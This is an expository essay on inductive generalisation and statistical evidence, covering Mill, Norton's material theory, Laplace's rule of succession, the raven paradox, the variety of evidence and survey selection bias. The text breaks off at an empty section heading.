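# Confirming instances and causal mechanisms as evidence for a generalisation

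## Why one sample is sometimes enough

Inductive generalisation is the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, these patients recovered after taking the drug, so other patients will too. An investigator can support such a step by collecting more cases that agree with it, called confirming instances, or by finding out what produces the result and checking that the same cause is at work elsewhere. There is an old dispute about how strongly confirming instances support a generalisation, and the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave it its best-known form in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*. He asked why one instance is sometimes enough to settle a general claim, while in other matters a huge number of agreeing instances, with no known exception, does very little to support it. He added that anyone who could answer this question would have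 solved the problem of induction.

Mill's own examples make the puzzle hard to dismiss. When a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, we take the description to hold for every sample there will ever be, provided we trust the chemist's accuracy. Someone who asks for the experiment to be repeated is worried that the chemist made a mistake, and would accept a single good repeat. Everyone who had ever looked at a crow had seen a black one, yet Mill thought that one reliable witness's report of a grey crow in a half-explored region should outweigh all those observations.

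For as long as they had kept records, Europeans wrongly believed that all swans were white. They also believed, correctly, that human heads grow above the shoulders, although the Roman naturalist Pliny reported otherwise. The two claims had similar numbers of confirming instances, but the second is better supported because people know that colour varies easily within a kind of bird, while the position of the head does not vary within a kind of mammal.

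Mill allowed that counting instances can support a general claim, but only if we would have come across any exceptions that existed. Someone who had seen only European swans could not claim this. In other cases, Mill relied on causes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the many generalisations people have already made support a broader one, that every phenomenon has discoverable sufficient conditions. On this account, an investigator who assumes the broader generalisation can list the possible causes of something and eliminate them one at a time. But nature is not uniform in general, since it rains on some days and not on others. Mill conceded in a footnote that an induction about magnets or planets needs uniformity only among magnets or planets, and would hold even if the weather were pure chance. The rest of this section defends a similar view.

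### Bismuth and wax

"A Material Theory of Induction", by the philosopher of science John Norton (2003), compares two inferences. One goes from "some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C" to "all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C". The other goes from "some samples of wax melt at 91 °C" to "all samples of wax melt at 91 °C". Both have the form "some A are B, so all A are B", which logicians call enumerative induction. A few samples are accepted as enough for chemistry books to give an element's melting point, but they would not be enough to give one for wax.

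One sample can be enough to establish the melting point of bismuth but not of wax because the materials differ, even though the inferences have the same form. Bismuth is an element, so its samples share what fixes the melting point, even if they differ in shape and origin. "Wax" is a common name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and two lumps can differ in what fixes their melting points. A hundred lumps from the same block would all give the same result, but they would tell the buyer of a different candle no more than the first lump did.

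Norton concludes that chemists can generalise about an element because its samples are generally alike in their physical properties. The form "some A are B, so all are" doesn't justify the inference. He calls the fact that does justify it the material postulate, because it concerns the inference's matter rather than its form. A plainer name is "background fact", meaning something true of a kind of thing that makes one member a good guide to the others. The word "generally" is necessary because some elements are exceptions. Sulfur, for example, has several solid forms with different melting points, so one sample of sulfur is a poorer guide than one sample of bismuth. This exception is also a fact of chemistry, and a chemist who knows it knows what to check.

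When the risk in an inference lies in a particular claim about elements or hydrocarbons, a cautious person can investigate that claim. The risk is hard even to estimate when it lies entirely in a general rule of inference. With wax, the useful step is to find out what is in it. A generalisation about one exact blend might then need very few samples.

A longer example in Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) shows how much knowledge can support a generalisation from a single sample. Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue, through several thousand crystallisations, to get a few tenths of a gram of radium salt. Her ninety-four-page thesis of 1903 has only a few sentences on the shape of the crystals, which looked to her exactly like those of barium chloride. Ten years later, Ernest Rutherford's survey of radioactive substances gave this as a fact about radium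 salts in general, though very few such crystals had ever existed.

It can be reasonable to infer the crystal form of a substance from one sample. Around 1800 the French mineralogist René Just Haüy proposed that every crystalline substance consists of tiny identical blocks, and so has one characteristic form. Given that principle, one good sample is enough to deduce the form of all samples, and the only risk is that the principle is false. As Haüy stated it, it was false, since carbon crystallises as both graphite and diamond, and titanium oxide forms three distinct minerals. A weaker version survives ("generally, one substance, one form"), and a chemist who relies on it knowingly assumes that the substance has no second form. Norton argues that Curie was protected even if that assumption failed, because she claimed only that radium chloride matched barium chloride, and the two metals behave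 so alike that a second form in one would probably turn up in the other. Soon afterwards, the crystallographer F. Rinne compared the bromides of the two metals and found the same close match.

Chemists also had to learn which property to generalise. Table salt normally grows as cubes, but it can grow as octahedra in the presence of urea. So "salt crystals are cubes" fails, while "salt crystals belong to the cubic system" (three equal axes at right angles) holds. A cube-shaped salt crystal is a confirming instance of both claims. Generalising is also difficult when one name covers different substances, as "wax" does. Haüy found that samples of a mineral called heavy spar differed by three and a half degrees in their cleavage angles, which his theory did not allow. The Sicilian samples were barium sulphate and the ones from Derbyshire were strontium sulphate.

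### Why a better rule does not help

An example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman suggests that no general rule, stated without any chemistry, can allow the inference from one sample for bismuth but not for wax. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same stones support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", by the same form of argument and with the same number of instances. But for emeralds first examined after T, the first claim predicts green and the second predicts blue. Examining more emeralds today does not help to decide between the claims, since each new stone counts as an instance of both.

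Everybody agrees that "grue" is a bad word to generalise with, but it is hard to explain why using a rule about form. W. V. O. Quine proposed that "green" names a natural kind, a division that exists in nature, and "grue" does not. Norton replies that there is no general account of natural kinds to write into the rule. In practice people identify the kinds from the central terms of their best current theories, and so rely on facts about the subject. Some philosophers define natural kinds as the ones that support induction, which makes the rule circular. Norton's book also gives the example of being a perfect cube, which is surely as natural as any property, but generalising it still fails for salt. A list of approved words also wouldn't show how strong any particular generalisation is.

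This argument rests on the failure of the candidates so far, which cannot prove that no universal rule exists. Many philosophers think the probability calculus is such a rule, but it needs inputs. To work out how one white swan affects the probability that all swans are white, one needs a figure for how likely a white swan would be if the claim were false, and that figure has to come from what people know about birds. So whether or not induction has a universal logic, judging a particular finding requires particular facts about its subject.

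### Where the background facts come from

An obvious objection is that chemists had to generalise from samples to learn that samples of an element are alike. That generalisation needed its own background fact, which someone also learned by generalising, and so on backwards. This looks like the problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, that any argument from experience for trusting experience is circular.

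Norton first replied, in 2003, that this regress is harmless. He argued that scientists already trace background facts to their grounds when someone asks them for reasons, whereas a general rule of induction would need a second rule to justify it, then a third, and nobody can carry that out. He left open where the chain of facts stops, but suggested that it might stop in brute facts of experience.

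That was too quick, and Norton (2020) reports the critics' main objections in *The Problem of Induction*. John Worrall pointed out that brute facts are presumably about single things, so somewhere along the chain a general claim has to appear with nothing general to support it. Thomas Kelly argued that just before anyone's first piece of inductive knowledge, a person has only observations and what follows from them by deduction, and none of this seems fit to serve as the background fact for a first step. Schurz and Thorn argued that the supporting facts must become more and more general as one goes back, so the chain never ends.

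The later reply has two parts. The first is that investigators can adopt the general fact they need as a hypothesis before they have support for it, but they must then find that support or give up the inference that used it. The second is that in a developed science, findings in different areas support one another, rather than each depending on a more general fact. Norton's example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and found in each that when one capacity for work disappeared, another replaced it. Each branch had its own experiments, and each branch that obeyed the law made it more credible in the others. Some of this support is circular. Norton accepts this, and holds that a circle is harmful only where it leads to a contradiction or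 leaves the answer undetermined.

This reply seems weak against a sceptic who doubts everything at once. People support their provisional assumptions through further inductions, but those also start from assumptions that have not yet been supported. A set of claims can support each other and still be false. Norton expects further evidence to decide between rival sets of claims, but a sceptic will ask what justifies that expectation. Elliott Sober, who had earlier come close to the same view of background theories, concluded that Hume's sceptical thesis stands even though his argument for it fails.

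The reply is good enough for anyone with a smaller question than Hume's. A person judging whether bismuth's melting point generalises needs the background fact to have support that does not come from the bismuth sample itself. Chemists had already provided that support by measuring many other elements and properties and finding the results consistent from sample to sample. A single case never generalises unaided, so counting instances still matters. The many earlier samples support a broader claim about elements, and one sample of bismuth can settle the matter because it relies on that claim.

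Ruth Weintraub raised a different worry, which matters more in practice. Suppose that bismuth is an element, but a chemist believes it is a mixture or has no opinion. Surely that chemist has no good reason to generalise from a few samples. Norton answers that the fault lies in the chemist's beliefs and not in the logic, and his book separates the question of which inferences are sound from the question of how anyone can know that a given one is. That seems right as philosophy, but a doctor reading a trial has to answer the second question, and she can't use a background fact that nobody has checked, even if it happens to be true.

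### Causes, mechanisms and three doubts

A melting point can be generalised without any claim about its cause. Most medical findings cannot, and discussing them requires four more terms, which can be defined using an old treatment. *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (Norton, 2002) includes, among its examples of knowledge by bare enumeration, the finding that maggots clean wounds and help them heal.

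A *correlation* is a pattern in which two things occur together more often, or less often, than they would if they were unrelated. If wounds with maggots come clean more often than wounds without, that is a correlation. A *cause* is something that makes a difference to an outcome. Maggots are a cause of clean wounds if taking them away would leave fewer wounds clean. An *intervention* changes one factor from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. A surgeon intervenes by tossing a coin for each patient and putting maggots in the wound if it lands heads. With enough patients, the maggots will most probably be the only systematic difference between the two groups, so they most probably caused any difference in healing. A *mechanism* is the organised set of parts and activities through which a cause produces its effect, though philosophers disagree about the details of this definition.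 Part of the mechanism here is that the maggots inhibit bacterial infection.

A list of wounds that healed after maggots had been in them does not show that the maggots caused the healing. Norton observes that Mill's methods for finding causes take us from "A's are followed by B's" to "A's cause B's", which adds a term, "cause", that the instances lacked.

A small number of cases can be enough even when nobody knows the mechanism. People cleaned wounds with maggots before they knew about the bacteria, and salted their food before they knew about the micro-organisms that salt destroys. The clearest case is bismuth, because by the early nineteenth century, after the work of Antoine Lavoisier and his successors, chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, and that classification was enough to make one sample a good guide to the rest. They could explain why elements have their properties,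 in terms of electrons bound to atomic nuclei, only after the quantum theory of the 1920s, so for about a century they generalised soundly from a few samples without knowing the mechanism. Norton notes that knowing the mechanism gave them a much firmer basis for judging which gaps in the periodic table might hold undiscovered elements.

A known mechanism is one of several kinds of background fact that can support a generalisation. Others are membership of a well-understood class, a close likeness to something familiar, as with radium and barium, random sampling, and a thorough search for exceptions. Medicine relies on mechanisms more than chemistry does because its classes are often a poor basis for generalising. A diagnosis can be as loose a category as "wax", covering patients who differ in the very respect that determines whether a drug works.

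Suppose a field surgeon has seen forty wounds with maggots in them, and thirty-five became clean. A colleague might doubt the finding in three ways, which people often confuse.

She might doubt the frequency, because thirty-five out of forty could be luck and the true rate among wounds of this sort could be lower. Examining more wounds of the same sort will resolve that doubt.

Someone who sees that wounds with maggots come clean might doubt that the maggots are the cause. Perhaps flies mostly reach shallow, open wounds, which come clean anyway. Another four hundred wounds that pick up maggots in the same way would repeat the pattern for the same reason, so they wouldn't resolve the doubt. Tossing a coin to decide which wounds get maggots would resolve it, because a wound's depth would no longer affect whether it gets them.

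Even if she accepts that maggots clean these wounds, and at that rate, she might doubt that the finding extends to her patient. The surgeon's patients were young soldiers with battlefield injuries, and hers is an old man with a burn. The soldiers are the study cases, where the finding was made, and the old man is the target case, to which she wants to extend it. Neither a larger sample of soldiers nor a perfect experiment on them would include any burns. She needs a background fact that connects the study cases to the target case, and the mechanism is an obvious candidate. If the maggots work by holding back infection, she can ask whether infection is keeping this burn from healing. The wax example raises only this doubt about extending a finding. Nobody disputes that the lump melted at 91 °C or that heat melted it, but the next candle may melt at a different temperature.

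## How much each further confirming case tells you

The surgeon's colleague could resolve her doubt about the frequency by examining more wounds of the same sort, though she would learn less from each one than from the one before. The arithmetic is simplest when every case so far has had the same result.

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the probability that the next case will agree with the earlier ones. After s successes in n trials, his *rule of succession* puts the probability of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success out of one gives 2/3, ten out of ten give 11/12, and a hundred out of a hundred give 101/102. The surgeon's thirty-five clean wounds out of forty give 36/42, or about 86%.

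Laplace assumed a uniform prior, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The rule can be derived by imagining a marker dropped at random on a line, with its distance along the line as the success rate. Each trial is a ball dropped at random on the same line, and it counts as a success if the ball lands to the left of the marker. After n trials there are n + 1 objects on the line, with n + 2 gaps between and around them. Nobody knows how wide the gaps are, so the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. The s balls to the left of the marker make s + 1 gaps on that side, so the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

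When results are mixed, a more familiar measure is the standard error, roughly how far an observed rate tends to lie from the true one by chance. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of cases. For thirty-five wounds out of forty, it is about 5 percentage points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the observed one, so here it is probably between 77% and 98%. Because of the square root, the surgeon would need 160 wounds to halve the error, and 640 to halve it again.

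That formula is useless when nothing has gone wrong, because it gives an error of zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a different calculation for surgeons who have never had a disaster with an operation, at a time when some were claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery. If the true risk is p, the chance of n operations without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a surgeon with n clean operations can take 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the risk, since a higher risk would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. This *rule of three* is accurate enough for n above 30. The planners of a safety study of the painkiller methoxyflurane used it, according to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*: if none of 1,250 patients had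 liver trouble, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

| Cases (n) | Chance that the next succeeds, if all n did | Rise from one further success | 95% upper bound on the failure rate, if none failed | Standard error, if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 8.3 points | 95% | 50 points |
| 10 | 91.7% | 0.64 points | 26% | 16 points |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.0095 points | 3.0% | 5 points |
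| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0001 points | 0.3% | 1.6 points |

The first ten successes raise the chance that the next case will succeed from 50% to about 92%, and the following ninety add only 7 points. Someone deciding whether to try a drug once could reasonably stop collecting cases early. But a regulator who worries about a fatal reaction in one patient in a thousand needs about 3,000 patients without one, and the last thousand matter as much to her as the first.

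An upper bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. Suppose a new operation has killed none of thirty patients, and the old one is known to kill 2%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% for the new operation, but a hospital that rejected it because 10% is higher than 2% would be mistaking a lack of data for evidence of danger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions can backfire, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. Drug regulators' guidance also applies the rule of three to reactions that doctors report only after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can give a reaction nobody saw in the trials a higher official frequency than its true one.

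### When the cases are not interchangeable

Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied to survival. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and a man of eighty has an 81/82 chance. In real mortality tables, the older person has the lower chance. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, quotes American figures of 99.9% for a man of twenty and 70% for a woman of a hundred.

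The years of a life differ in a way that matters, but the rule does not account for this difference. An investigator who uses the rule must treat the cases as *exchangeable*, which means that their order and identity carry no information. Three successes and a failure, for example, must be equally probable in any order. The patients in a trial may be exchangeable to a doctor who knows nothing about them individually, but not once she learns that some are diabetic.

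Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the idea of exchangeability to the English logician W. E. Johnson, who stated it in 1924, and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that anyone who treats an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as if each case were a draw from a pool with a fixed but unknown success rate. After enough cases, they must expect future successes at close to the observed rate, almost regardless of their initial beliefs.

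Zabell considers this theorem a solution to Hume's problem of induction. It shows that a person who regards past and future cases as exchangeable must learn from the past to be consistent. But Hume's sceptic would ask why she regards them as exchangeable, and the theorem gives no reason. In practice the reason comes from knowledge of the subject. The colleague with the burned old man doubts that the old man is exchangeable with the young soldiers.

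Norton describes a set-up in which Laplace's rule would be right. An urn holds a huge number of biased coins, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally common. Someone draws one coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable, and the uniform prior matches the actual distribution of biases in the urn. Norton thinks few real problems resemble this one.

### The next case and all the cases

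Even where the rule applies, the next case can have a high probability of conforming while the general claim has a very low probability of being true. If an investigator has examined n of a population's N members and all n conform, then with a uniform prior, the probability that all N conform is (n + 1)/(N + 1).

For the first n balls all to land left of the marker, the marker must be the rightmost of n + 1 objects, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the chance that all N balls land there is 1/(N + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the formula. If a drug has worked in all of the first 100 patients out of 10,000, the next patient has a 99% chance of success, but the probability that it works in all 10,000 is about 1%. As N grows without limit, the probability of the general claim goes to zero.

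Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1, adding that they were far better for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. By Zabell's calculation, the same assumptions give a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next four thousand years. A more extreme example is the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reports that it has held for all even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸. But there are infinitely many even numbers, so with a uniform prior the conjecture would still have a probability of zero.

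Some writers accepted this result. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan held that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future would always match the past. The philosopher C. D. Broad reached the formula again in 1918 by considering draws from an urn containing a limited number of balls, and many people saw it as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability.

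The problem is the uniform prior, which treats every number of conforming members from 0 to N as equally likely. It gives the claim that all N conform a starting probability of only 1/(N + 1). For an unlimited population that probability is zero, so someone who adopts the prior is certain from the outset that the generalisation is false, even though the prior seems to express ignorance. She also gives odds of 99 to 1 that fewer than 99% of members conform, which few chemists would accept for a generalisation about the melting point of an element.

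Within a year of Broad's paper, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving the general claim a positive starting probability. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out an example in which he gave half the starting probability to the claim that all cases conform and spread the other half evenly over the possible rates of conformity. After n conforming cases, the general claim then has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the probability Laplace's rule gives that just the next case will conform. After ten conforming cases, Haldane's prior gives a 23/24 chance that the next eleven will all conform, while Laplace's gives 1/2.

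### One success against twenty-eight

A variant of this calculation shows how one sample of bismuth can be stronger evidence for a generalisation than a long run of cases in another subject. Suppose an investigator assigns a probability of 0.9 to all members of a kind behaving alike. If they do, either all of them will pass some test or none will, and she thinks these equally likely. She assigns the remaining 0.1 to the possibility that members vary, with every success rate equally likely. She then tests one member, and it passes.

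| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a pass | Probability after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 |
| None pass | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Members vary, rate unknown | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.1 |

A pass had a probability of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Dividing each possibility's contribution by this total gives the last column. The next member is certain to pass if all of them do, and has a 2/3 chance if they vary, so its probability of passing is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 29/30, or about 97%. An investigator who started with the uniform prior alone would reach 29/30 only after 28 passes in a row.

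The probability that members behave alike was 0.9 both before and after the test, because a first pass was equally likely whether or not they do. The pass showed only which way the members behave, if they do behave alike. Similarly, the first measurement of a melting point picks out one value, but from many possibilities instead of two. Evidence for uniformity starts with the second case. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that, with this kind of prior, n successes in a row multiply the odds on uniformity by (n + 1)/2, which is 1 for one success, 1.5 for two and 5.5 for ten.

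The physician Galen argued in the second century that seeing something happen once cannot show whether it happens always, usually, half the time or rarely.

If a second investigator gives uniformity a starting probability of 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the chance that the next member passes after one pass is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, barely above the 0.67 that the uniform prior gives alone. This investigator would need fifteen passes in a row to reach 29/30. The two investigators have the same evidence and follow the same rules of probability, and differ only in their prior beliefs about the kind.

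De Morgan had made much the same point in words by 1847. He wrote that if we strongly believe in uniform laws, the first instance of something new counts for as much as many instances would if we didn't.

The accuracy of the first investigator's predictions depends on whether the 0.9 is right. If nine in ten properties of this sort are uniform, people who reason this way will be right about the second case 29 times in 30. If only one in ten is, they will still be 97% sure but will be right 70% of the time. The figure has to come from background facts. Refusing to choose one does not help, because Norton shows that if an investigator allows every possible prior, the probability of the next sunrise can still be anything from 0 to 1 after any number of sunrises.

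A single genuine failure would also end this kind of confidence. Ten passes would bring the first investigator's probability that all members pass to 0.98, but a failure on the eleventh would reduce it to zero. Laplace's rule would then give the next member an 11/13 chance of passing. In practice, a chemist whose eleventh sample melted at the wrong temperature would first suspect the thermometer or the purity of the sample, but the model leaves out these sources of error.

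### When an agreeing case counts for nothing, or against

So far every agreeing case has either supported the claim or made no difference to it. In the 1920s the French philosopher Jean Nicod turned this into the principle that an A that is B confirms "all A are B". Carl Hempel derived an odd conclusion from it in the 1940s. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is a non-black thing that isn't a raven, so by Nicod's criterion it confirms the second claim. If whatever confirms a claim also confirms its equivalents, the shoe also confirms that all ravens are black.

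Bayesians usually accept that a non-black shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black, but argue that the support is tiny. They measure the strength of evidence by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A factor of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. Suppose there are a thousand ravens, and the only alternative to "all are black" is that a hundred of them are not. Picking a raven at random and finding that it is black gives a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Picking a non-black object at random, from a billion or so, and finding that it isn't a raven gives a factor of about 1.0000001, so it would take roughly a million such objects to provide as much support as one black raven.

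How cases are chosen matters as much as the numbers. Picking up a white shoe in a shoe shop gives no evidence about whether all ravens are black, because the object could not have been a raven. Finding a raven by looking only among black objects doesn't test for a direct counterexample either, because the search could not have turned up a raven of another colour. A raven chosen without regard to colour is good evidence for the generalisation because it might have been white.

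The statistician I. J. Good rejected Nicod's criterion in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967). He imagines that we live in one of two worlds and don't know which. One has a hundred crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has a thousand black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. A bird picked at random from all the birds in our world turns out to be a black crow. This was about ten times as likely in the second world, where crows are more common, so the black crow is strong evidence that we live in that world and that "all crows are black" is false.

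The fact that the bird is a crow favours the world with many crows by about ten to one. Its black colour favours the world where all crows are black, but only by 1,001 to 1,000. If the person had set out to pick a crow, only the colour would have counted as evidence, and the case would have supported the claim very slightly.

Hempel argued that Nicod's criterion should apply only where there is no background information, and Good's example includes plenty. This restriction may save the criterion as a principle of logic, but it makes the criterion useless for judging a finding, since anyone who examines crows or patients has background information. A doctor who hears of one more patient who did well needs to know how that patient came to her attention, and whether she would have heard of a patient who did badly.

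### Why varied cases usually tell more

The Bayes factor also explains why an investigator should usually prefer a varied set of cases to a uniform one of the same size. Suppose a drug has helped a hundred patients under sixty. One hypothesis is that it helps 90% of patients of any age. A rival is that it helps 90% of patients under sixty, while older patients recover 30% of the time, with or without it. Each recovery in a patient under sixty has a Bayes factor of 1 between these hypotheses, so another would not help to decide between them. A single recovery in a patient of seventy has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the first hypothesis.

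The investigator has reason to seek out older patients only because she is not sure that all patients are exchangeable regardless of age. Each new kind of patient tests one way in which the pool might really be several pools, as the name "wax" covers several mixtures. Variety is therefore worth having only if a serious rival hypothesis links the difference between patients to recovery. No such hypothesis exists for the first letter of a patient's surname, so varying it would not help.

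Philosophers have tried to turn this advice into a theorem. *The variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau and Grenier, 2017) defines that thesis as the claim that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. It reports that formal work has shown the thesis to fail in some cases. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found the best-known failures by studying reports from sources that may be unreliable.

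Two positive reports from the same laboratory can support a hypothesis more strongly than two from separate laboratories. Suppose each laboratory has a one-in-five chance of being competent, in which case its reports are always true. An incompetent laboratory reports a positive result at random, one time in five, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports then multiply the odds on the hypothesis by about 5.1 if they come from separate laboratories, and by 7.25 if they come from the same one. An incompetent laboratory would seldom produce two positives in a row, so the second report is evidence that the laboratory is competent, which makes the first report more credible too.

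The result depends on how an incompetent laboratory errs. If it always reports a positive result, a second report from the same laboratory adds nothing, and the factor stays at 1.25. Reports from two separate laboratories give 1.56. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, made this change to the model, replacing sources that guess with sources that have a systematic bias. He found that the thesis then held when he compared fully independent sources with fully dependent ones, but when he allowed degrees of independence between the two, more independence sometimes gave weaker confirmation. Jürgen Landes, in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these counterexamples disappear with a better one.

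The thesis seems to have fewer exceptions in more realistic models. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes modelled both biased instruments and good instruments that make occasional random errors. They found that the thesis failed in a much smaller range of cases than in earlier models, and that it held in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. Whether it failed depended on how often each kind of instrument gives false positives compared with true ones.

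Paul Horwich defends varied evidence differently, arguing that it is valuable because it eliminates more rival hypotheses, as the older patient does in the drug example. Landes, in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, shows that for many reasonable measures of variety, one can construct cases where the less varied evidence confirms more strongly. This is a serious objection to a general theorem that more varied evidence confirms more strongly, because a measure of variety that ignores the rivals can give credit for differences that don't matter, like the surnames. It is a weaker objection to the practice, because an investigator who has a particular rival in mind can ask how probable the next result would be under each hypothesis without measuring variety.

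Whether a researcher should repeat a test or vary it depends on what she doubts. If she mainly worries that a laboratory's first result was a fluke, she should ask the same laboratory to run the test again. If she suspects that something in its method produces positive results regardless of the truth, she should send the next sample elsewhere. If she trusts the result but doubts that it applies to patients over sixty, she should test a patient over sixty next.

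## Errors that more cases do not remove

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the cases counted represent the rest, but the field surgeon's forty wounds, thirty-five of them clean, may not. If soldiers whose wounds festered tended to die on the way to the field hospital, the surgeon saw too few failures, and counting four thousand wounds in the same hospital would not correct the error.

Statisticians divide the error in an estimate into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the truth and the result a method would give on average if someone repeated the whole study many times. *Variance* measures how widely those repeats would scatter around their own average, and it is the square of the standard error. For an average of n independent cases, it equals σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of single cases. The average squared distance from the truth is then

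mean squared error = bias² + σ²/n

The error in any one result is its distance from the method's average plus the bias. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because results above the method's average balance those below it, which leaves the variance and the squared bias. Only the variance depends on the number of cases, and it shrinks as cases accumulate.

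Suppose about half of all patients recover, so σ is 0.5, and the way an investigator finds patients makes the recovery rate look 0.05 too high.

| Cases (n) | Standard error | Bias | Typical error (root of the mean squared error) | Chance that the 95% interval contains the truth | Unbiased random sample with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 83% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 11% | 91 |
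| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.050 | practically 0 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.050 | practically 0 | 100 |

Going from 100 cases to 10,000 reduces the typical error by less than a third, but the interval, which usually contains the true value at 100 cases, almost never contains it at 10,000. However many cases this investigator collects, the result will never be more accurate than one from a fair random sample of 100.

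### Who gets into the count

*Selection* causes bias when cases with one result are more likely to be counted than cases with another. This bias is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true figure. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected dose counts from state and local offices. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts.

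The Delphi-Facebook survey recruited people through their Facebook news feeds and had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave, from households whose mobile number or email address the bureau held. Axios-Ipsos had about 1,000 per wave, from a panel recruited by post, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members without them. By mid-May 2021, Delphi-Facebook overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios-Ipsos by about 4. The Axios-Ipsos 95% interval contained the CDC's figure in ten of eleven waves, while the Delphi-Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. The CDC's counts also had errors, because some reports arrived late, but even a 10% error would move the vaccination rate by at most 10 points.

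Xiao-Li Meng, one of the paper's authors, had earlier worked out an exact formula for this kind of error:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated. In a random sample ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, which is about 1/16,000 for 255 million American adults. With 250,000 responses the square root in the formula is about 32, and σ was about 0.5, so a ρ of only 0.011 produces an error of 17 points. That is about 170 times what chance would typically produce, although most people would dismiss a correlation that small.

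A simple random sample of m people has a mean squared error of σ²/m. With σ² = 0.25, this equals the square of the survey's 0.17 error when m is 0.25/0.0289, or about 9. The survey was therefore about as accurate as a simple random sample of 9 people, a number statisticians call its effective sample size. Bradley and colleagues put this at less than 10 for Delphi-Facebook in April 2021, 99.99% smaller than the actual sample size.

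Under Meng's formula, more cases can eventually remove the error, because N − n, the number of people who have not answered, is zero once everyone has. Reaching that point is possible in a census but not when a doctor generalises to future patients.

Survey organisations try to correct for selection by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Delphi-Facebook did not weight for education, and its respondents included too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse did weight for education and race, and its estimate in late May was still more than ten points too high. Weighting cannot help if vaccinated people are more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education. To test Delphi-Facebook's cruder method, Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March wave of Axios-Ipsos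 using only age and gender, and the estimate was two points too high. Delphi-Facebook's own estimate was eleven points too high, so most of the difference came from how the surveys found people.

The large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their error grew from only a few percentage points in January. A constant error would have cancelled out when estimates from different dates were compared, so the surveys could still have shown the change over time.

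A smaller survey is not necessarily more accurate. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an effective sample size of 2, and one with a median of 2,700 had an effective sample size of only 9. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a vaccination benchmark and found that 29 differed from it by more than sampling error could explain. The median error was 9.8 points.

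### Who takes the treatment

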